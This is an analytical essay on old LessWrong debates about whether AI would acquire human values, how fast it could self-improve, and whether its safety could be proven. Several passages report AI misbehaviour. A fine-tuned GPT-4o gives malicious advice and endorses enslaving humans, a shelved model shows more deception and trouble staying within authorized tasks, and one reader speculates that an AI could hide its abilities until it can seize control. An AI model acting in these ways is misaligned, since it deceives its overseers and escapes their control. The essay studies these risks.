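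Yudkowsky's case depends on a forecast about the AIs people will actually build. Unknowns had a good point against the antiprediction, the argument that human-like minds are such a tiny fraction of possible minds that nobody should expect to get one. People don't pick an AI at random from all possible minds, just as they don't pick a bridge at random from all possible arrangements of steel, so the tiny fraction alone is not a good reason to expect strange values. To support the forecast, Yudkowsky has to show that the methods people use would fail to give an AI human values even when people try to, and in 2008 nobody knew what those methods would be.

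### Evidence from language models

The methods developers ended up using relied heavily on imitation, though not the kind "Unknowns" described. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The resulting model can discuss a moral problem in familiar human terms, and conversation was among the first things these systems did well. "Unknowns" predicted this better than many people who imagined early AIs as coldly logical.

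The most important reply here, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is that engineers grow a modern AI rather than design it. They write the procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, but they don't choose the numbers or know what most of them do. So programmers can't copy their own minds into the machine, even if they want to. The book compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented birth control. Many different sets of drives would produce good behaviour in training, so that behaviour doesn't show which set the model has. The heaps of 7 to 48 pebbles are a small example of the same problem.

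A model can also imitate people without being like them. Yudkowsky has compared a language model to an actress who can play a drunk convincingly while sober. The comparison shows that fluent moral talk is weak evidence that a model has moral motives, but not that the model lacks them. Reliably decent behavior in unfamiliar situations would be better evidence.

Most chatbots are a poor test of whether an AI would come to share human values "without even trying", because their makers tried hard to instil them. Models that have had only the first stage of training are more informative. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What Is Right and Wrong to Do* (2022), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues found that the way such models represent phrases largely tracks people's views of which actions are acceptable. This supports what Unknowns said about understanding, but the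 evidence on behaviour is less encouraging. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents in which AIs behave well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Human writing can evidently make a model's behaviour better or worse, depending on the mixture its developers choose.

Later training can also undo good behaviour. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave humans, although the examples had nothing to do with either. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers trained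 the model on similar examples in which the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. They also produced the effect in a model without the usual alignment training.

The experiment is evidence against both sides. The altered model conversed as fluently as before, so its ability to talk with people did not preserve its values. Yet it became bad in a recognizably human way, as if it had learned what sort of character would secretly sabotage someone's code and then played that character everywhere. A mind with values entirely unlike ours would have no obvious reason to connect insecure code with tyranny.

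Deliberate effort does not always succeed either. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. These problems are far less serious than an AI wanting to destroy the world, and OpenAI caught them before release. But they arose even though the company was trying to align the model, which makes it hard to believe that an AI would acquire good values without such effort.

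Humans also deceive people and exceed their authority. Unknowns usually wrote as if an AI with human values would be safe, but human values include ambition and loyalty to one's own group. A LessWrong commenter who otherwise doubted the case for doom did not want a superintelligence to have either, and thought it would be easier and safer to give an AI only some human values. Someone would then have to make a deliberate effort to decide which values to leave out.

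## Doubts about fast takeoff and about the plan for Friendly AI

If programmers will give their AIs human values without trying, it matters much less how quickly those AIs improve or whether anyone can prove them safe. Unknowns disputed Yudkowsky on both points anyway, and asked whose values a Friendly AI would have.

### How fast an AI could improve itself

Unknown2 accused Yudkowsky of the planning fallacy and predicted that many people would eventually tell him "I told you so", but did not say which of his dates was wrong.

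The charge was reasonable when applied to the arrival of superintelligence, because AI researchers had been promising great things since the 1950s. It has little bearing on the speed of takeoff, because an AI could arrive decades late and still go from below human ability to far above it in a week. It applies best to the Singularity Institute's plan, which required solving Friendliness before anyone else built a superintelligence. If the institute underestimated how long solving Friendliness would take, it would lose the race, which should alarm anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fears.

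Unknown2 also gave a more specific reason to expect slow progress. Unknown2 argued that no mind can fully understand itself, so "insight into intelligence" may be impossible, or may come so slowly that Hanson turns out to be right. Insight was central to Yudkowsky's account of takeoff. In *Recursion, Magic*, he discussed EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's 1980s program that used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for a war game. It could rewrite those rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. EURISKO became champion of the game without ever having played a human, but its self-improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options.

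But a mind can improve itself without understanding itself completely. In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, one reader argued that a real AI would consist mostly of learned connections, and that their complexity would probably grow faster than the AI's ability to understand them. Another replied that an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it considers the new AI to be itself. The first reader described modern AI well, but the second was right that such an AI could still be improved. Engineers now routinely improve networks they don't understand by changing the training procedure and keeping whatever works.

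Yudkowsky's main argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) was mathematical. If you buy a bond and spend the interest, your total earnings grow by the same amount each year, so *y* = *mt*. If you reinvest the interest, growth depends on how much you already have, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially. An AI that gets better at improving itself is like the second investor. Yudkowsky argued that such a feedback loop should either peter out or explode, and that growth at a pace people could follow would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns". He had made the same argument in a post the day before, on 1 December, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*.

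To illustrate self-improvement that peters out, he described a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) that makes itself 20% faster. The faster version has time to find a few more improvements, which bring the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, but never beyond 25%, because each improvement leads to a further one only a fifth as large. If each led to a larger one, the gains would explode.

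But a reader of *Hard Takeoff* asked, "Why not estimate m?" Under the same equation, *y* doubles about every seven years if *m* is 10% a year and about every seven hours if it is 10% an hour. Diminishing returns don't have to be exactly right to produce gradual growth, either. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of the AI's current ability, so that d*y*/d*t* = *m*√*y*. If *y* starts at 1 and *m* is 1 per year, then *y* = (1 + *t*/2)², which is 36 after ten years and 121 after twenty. Any other power between 0 and 1 also gives growth that slows in percentage terms but never stops. So a much wider range of laws produces gradual growth than Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

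### The antiprediction about time

The other argument was Yudkowsky's antiprediction that a takeoff would need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19. He thought the region between them "isn't all that wide a target". His arithmetic is correct: at two gigahertz, 10^15 operations take 5.8 days and 10^19 take about 158 years, which he rounded to a week and a century.

The region is narrow only if one spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a takeoff is as likely to last between one and ten days as between ten and a hundred. Even then, the answer depends on the shortest and longest takeoffs one is willing to consider:

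| Range considered | Chance of less than 5.8 days | Chance of 5.8 days to 158 years |
|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% |
| One processor step to the age of the universe | 56% | 15% |
| One second to a million years | 42% | 30% |
| One hour to a thousand years | 31% | 58% |

Yudkowsky used the Planck time (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, the shortest interval with a clear meaning in physics) to show that there is nothing special about a week. But nobody thinks an AI could take off in a billionth of a second, and including such short times makes a takeoff of less than a week look more likely. Over the most sensible of these ranges, the region he dismissed is the most likely.

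The comparison with a lottery fails for a similar reason. The man who gave himself even odds of winning was wrong because the draw makes every ticket equally likely, but no such draw determines the length of a takeoff. Spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude is reasonable for someone who has no idea of the scale, but people have some idea of it here, because humans would do the early work and make the parts. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* made this point, adding that an AI would depend on the human economy for some time even after it became very intelligent. Someone else noted that it would have to test its theories, and gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which computation alone could not build.

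Yudkowsky admitted that this was "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". He also argued that slow AIs hardly matter, since a faster one will overtake them. That argument holds only if the faster AI appears before the slow ones have changed the world, perhaps by helping people prepare for its arrival.

Another reader complained in 2008 that people kept saying other outcomes were possible, and Yudkowsky kept answering that a fast takeoff was possible, as if that made it inevitable. This is a fair criticism of much of the exchange. When a reader called Phil asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff if he could not predict the speed, he compared the problem to predicting an asteroid's path. Astronomers may not know exactly where it will go, but they can estimate the size of the small region it must pass through to hit the Earth. The analogy is good, but astronomers know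 the laws of gravity, and Yudkowsky had no comparable law for AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* similarly argues that very high confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because its proponents had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments, though it does not claim that a consensus now exists against the idea.

The choice of strategy depends on whether the dangerous scenario is likely or certain. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* supposed that it had a 90% chance and that a survivable scenario had 10%. A plan that gave people a 1% chance of surviving the dangerous scenario but made the survivable one deadly would lower their overall chance of survival from 10% to 0.9%.

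### An AI that needs too much hardware

In the 2010 exchange about the bet, a critic of its terms suggested that an AI might be only slightly superhuman and require "immense quantities of hardware". Unknowns agreed and said there was a good chance that such an AI could not take off, or at least not within the week Unknowns allowed for the bet. It couldn't copy itself onto ordinary computers, and it would have to wait for people to build more powerful hardware. Unknowns thought Yudkowsky considered this scenario extremely unlikely because he expected the first AI to be far more intelligent than humanity from the start and to design nanotechnology that could control the planet.

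Yudkowsky could have given a better answer. He thought that hardware was far more advanced than AI theory, so once somebody found the right method, existing computers could suddenly think very fast. The AIs of 2026 fit Unknowns' picture better, since developers need enormous data centres to train the strongest ones. But running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a company that has just trained a model can run a great many copies at once. Even an AI that is only slightly superhuman could then do the work of a very large workforce.

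The best AIs already outdo leading experts at some research mathematics, yet none has rapidly advanced to superintelligence. That fits Unknowns' expectation of slow progress, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, who expected the sudden acceleration to begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* thought that if takeoff did not begin until then, people might have years or decades of warning. Another doubted that even six months of warning would help, because the AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to seize control.

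### Whether anyone could prove an AI safe

Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical proof that an AI's goals would survive its self-improvement, because testing seemed too weak. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the goals, an AI that rewrote itself a thousand times would have only about a 37% chance of keeping them.

Unknown2 replied that such a proof was impossible, and gave several arguments. One was based on the halting problem, the result that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Unknown2 argued that an AI would be so complicated that nobody could prove its original code free of bugs, including bugs that had no effect until it had improved itself a million times.

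*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, gives a more formal version of this argument. A program could run another program and then do something dangerous only if that other program stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts this but notes that engineers need to check only the program they are building, not every possible program, and can design it to be easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

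This answers the argument from the halting problem, but it doesn't make the proof easy. An anonymous reader was too optimistic in telling Unknown2 that proving an AI safe shouldn't be much more complicated than creating it. A programmer can write a few lines of code that search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop if they find one, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that this program never stops.

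Unknown2's favourite argument was about free will. Before making a choice, an agent considers both options possible, so it cannot yet know which it will choose. If a superintelligent AI doesn't know whether it will turn the universe into paperclips, then people, who are less intelligent, cannot know either. If someone showed the AI a proof that it would not do something, it would reply that it could do it if it wanted to.

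Unknown2's own example weakens this argument. Unknown2 could commit suicide but had "already decided to go on with life", and so knew what would happen. Similarly, an AI could be able to make paperclips if it wanted to, even if there were a proof that it would never want to. Unknown2 allowed that Yudkowsky might be right about this in theory, but argued that in practice some belief or circumstance could lead any intelligent being to take any particular action. This objection is more serious, because a useful proof would have to cover every situation the AI might face.

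Unknown2 described a program to show that even a deterministic agent can be unpredictable. The program has two possible actions. It finds out which one somebody has predicted and does the other, so nobody can correctly tell it what it will do.

But anyone who has read the code can predict the program's output perfectly by hiding the real prediction from it. They tell the program "X", write "Y" on a piece of paper, and are right every time. They can also prove that it will never do a third thing, such as erase the hard disk, because the code contains no such instruction. A safety proof only has to establish limits like this one, which hold even though the program can defeat any prediction it is shown.

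A reader called Emile raised the case of chess programs. Nobody can say in advance which move a strong program will make, but its programmers can prove that the move will be legal. Unknown2 answered that this works only because the program isn't intelligent, since an intelligent player could consider cheating. That can't be right as a general rule, because a website can refuse every illegal move a grandmaster tries to enter without making the grandmaster less intelligent. Unknown2 made a stronger point in adding that an AI might cheat while its opponent wasn't looking. The proof covers only the moves that the website accepts, so it doesn't rule out other ways of cheating, such as bribing the referee.

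There is a good argument for much of Unknown2's conclusion, though it isn't the argument about free will. A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. Legal chess moves have been defined exactly, but nobody has written an exact definition of "good for humanity". Self-improvement adds a difficulty that Yudkowsky's institute took seriously. An AI might replace itself only with a successor that it can prove safe, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent reasoner cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The AI therefore can't simply trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

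Some LessWrong commenters preferred to settle for less than proof. One suggested that adding a safeguard that works half the time might take less work than checking the code again to raise its reliability from 99.9% to 99.95%. Either would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the safeguard would do so only if it still worked half the time when the code had failed, and a hostile superintelligence would probably defeat it.

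Developers now rely on tests and safeguards of this kind because nobody can prove that a large language model has good goals. Unknown2 thought it might be easy to show at least that an AI was *unlikely* to destroy the world. Tests alone can't easily show even that, because many different sets of goals would produce the same good behaviour during testing.

### Whose values a Friendly AI would have

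Even if somebody solved these technical problems and the AI followed CEV, Yudkowsky's proposed extrapolation of what humanity would want, Unknown2 expected the result to horrify him because his personal morality differed so much from everyone else's.

Unknown2 thought most people would not share Yudkowsky's worry that enhanced people's goals could shift unnoticed, and cited it as one example of his disagreement with humanity. A reader called Houshalter replied that learning new values as one grows up is very different from deleting one's capacity for empathy. Someone who deleted it would become a psychopath with no regrets, but almost anyone would be horrified at the prospect beforehand. Another reader, johnlawrenceaspden, added that few people become sadists as they age, and few of those have "godlike superpowers". Yudkowsky's fear therefore seems quite ordinary, and is poor evidence that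 he disagrees with humanity.

Baughn accepted the prediction but doubted that Yudkowsky would be alone, writing, "Median humanity scares me." Baughn admitted it would be unfair to base the AI's values only on those of geeks or LessWrong members, but was not sure how much that mattered.

A defender of CEV could say that being horrified by a result is weak evidence that the result is bad. A Puritan from 1650 would be appalled by modern Boston, and might approve of it after learning more. However, if a good result might horrify the designers much as a failure would, they can't use their own reactions to tell whether the AI has worked as intended.

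Unknown also argued that everyone else was morally obliged to stop Yudkowsky from programming an AI. As Unknown understood Yudkowsky's theory, morality is the result of a complicated calculation in a person's brain. No two brains perform exactly the same calculation, so an AI built around Yudkowsky's morality would be immoral by everyone else's standards.

CEV partly answers this objection, since the AI's goals would be based on humanity's wishes rather than the programmer's. Even without CEV, the objection doesn't establish a duty to stop Yudkowsky. If stopping him meant that somebody else built a paperclip maximizer, almost everyone should prefer his AI, however odd his morality.

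At one point Unknown partly changed position. People's moralities are so complex that their details must differ, Unknown wrote, but they also contain "simplifying terms in favor of compromise", which might make everyone's morality the same in the end. As a toy model of how this could work, suppose each person's position on some question is a number, and everyone repeatedly moves halfway towards the average. Each round halves their differences, so after ten rounds less than 0.1% of the original disagreement remains. But if one person refuses to move, everyone else eventually ends up at that person's position. Compromise therefore produces a fair result only if nearly everyone is willing to compromise. Unknown doesn't seem to have been fully convinced that moralities would converge. In what appears to be a later comment, about Yudkowsky's alien Babyeaters, Unknown again concluded that human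 morality is less unified than Yudkowsky believes.

This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that programmers will give an AI a morality like their own without trying. If Yudkowsky grew up among humans and still ended up with values far from the human norm, a machine could easily do the same. Unknowns could answer that the two claims concern different degrees of similarity. For the world to survive, an AI only has to share the values that nearly everyone holds, such as not wanting humanity to die. People who agree on that can still be horrified by each other's plans for the future.

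But if programmers pass on their values without trying, whoever builds the first superintelligence will pass on theirs. By Unknown's reasoning, everyone else would then be as obligated to stop that person as to stop Yudkowsky.
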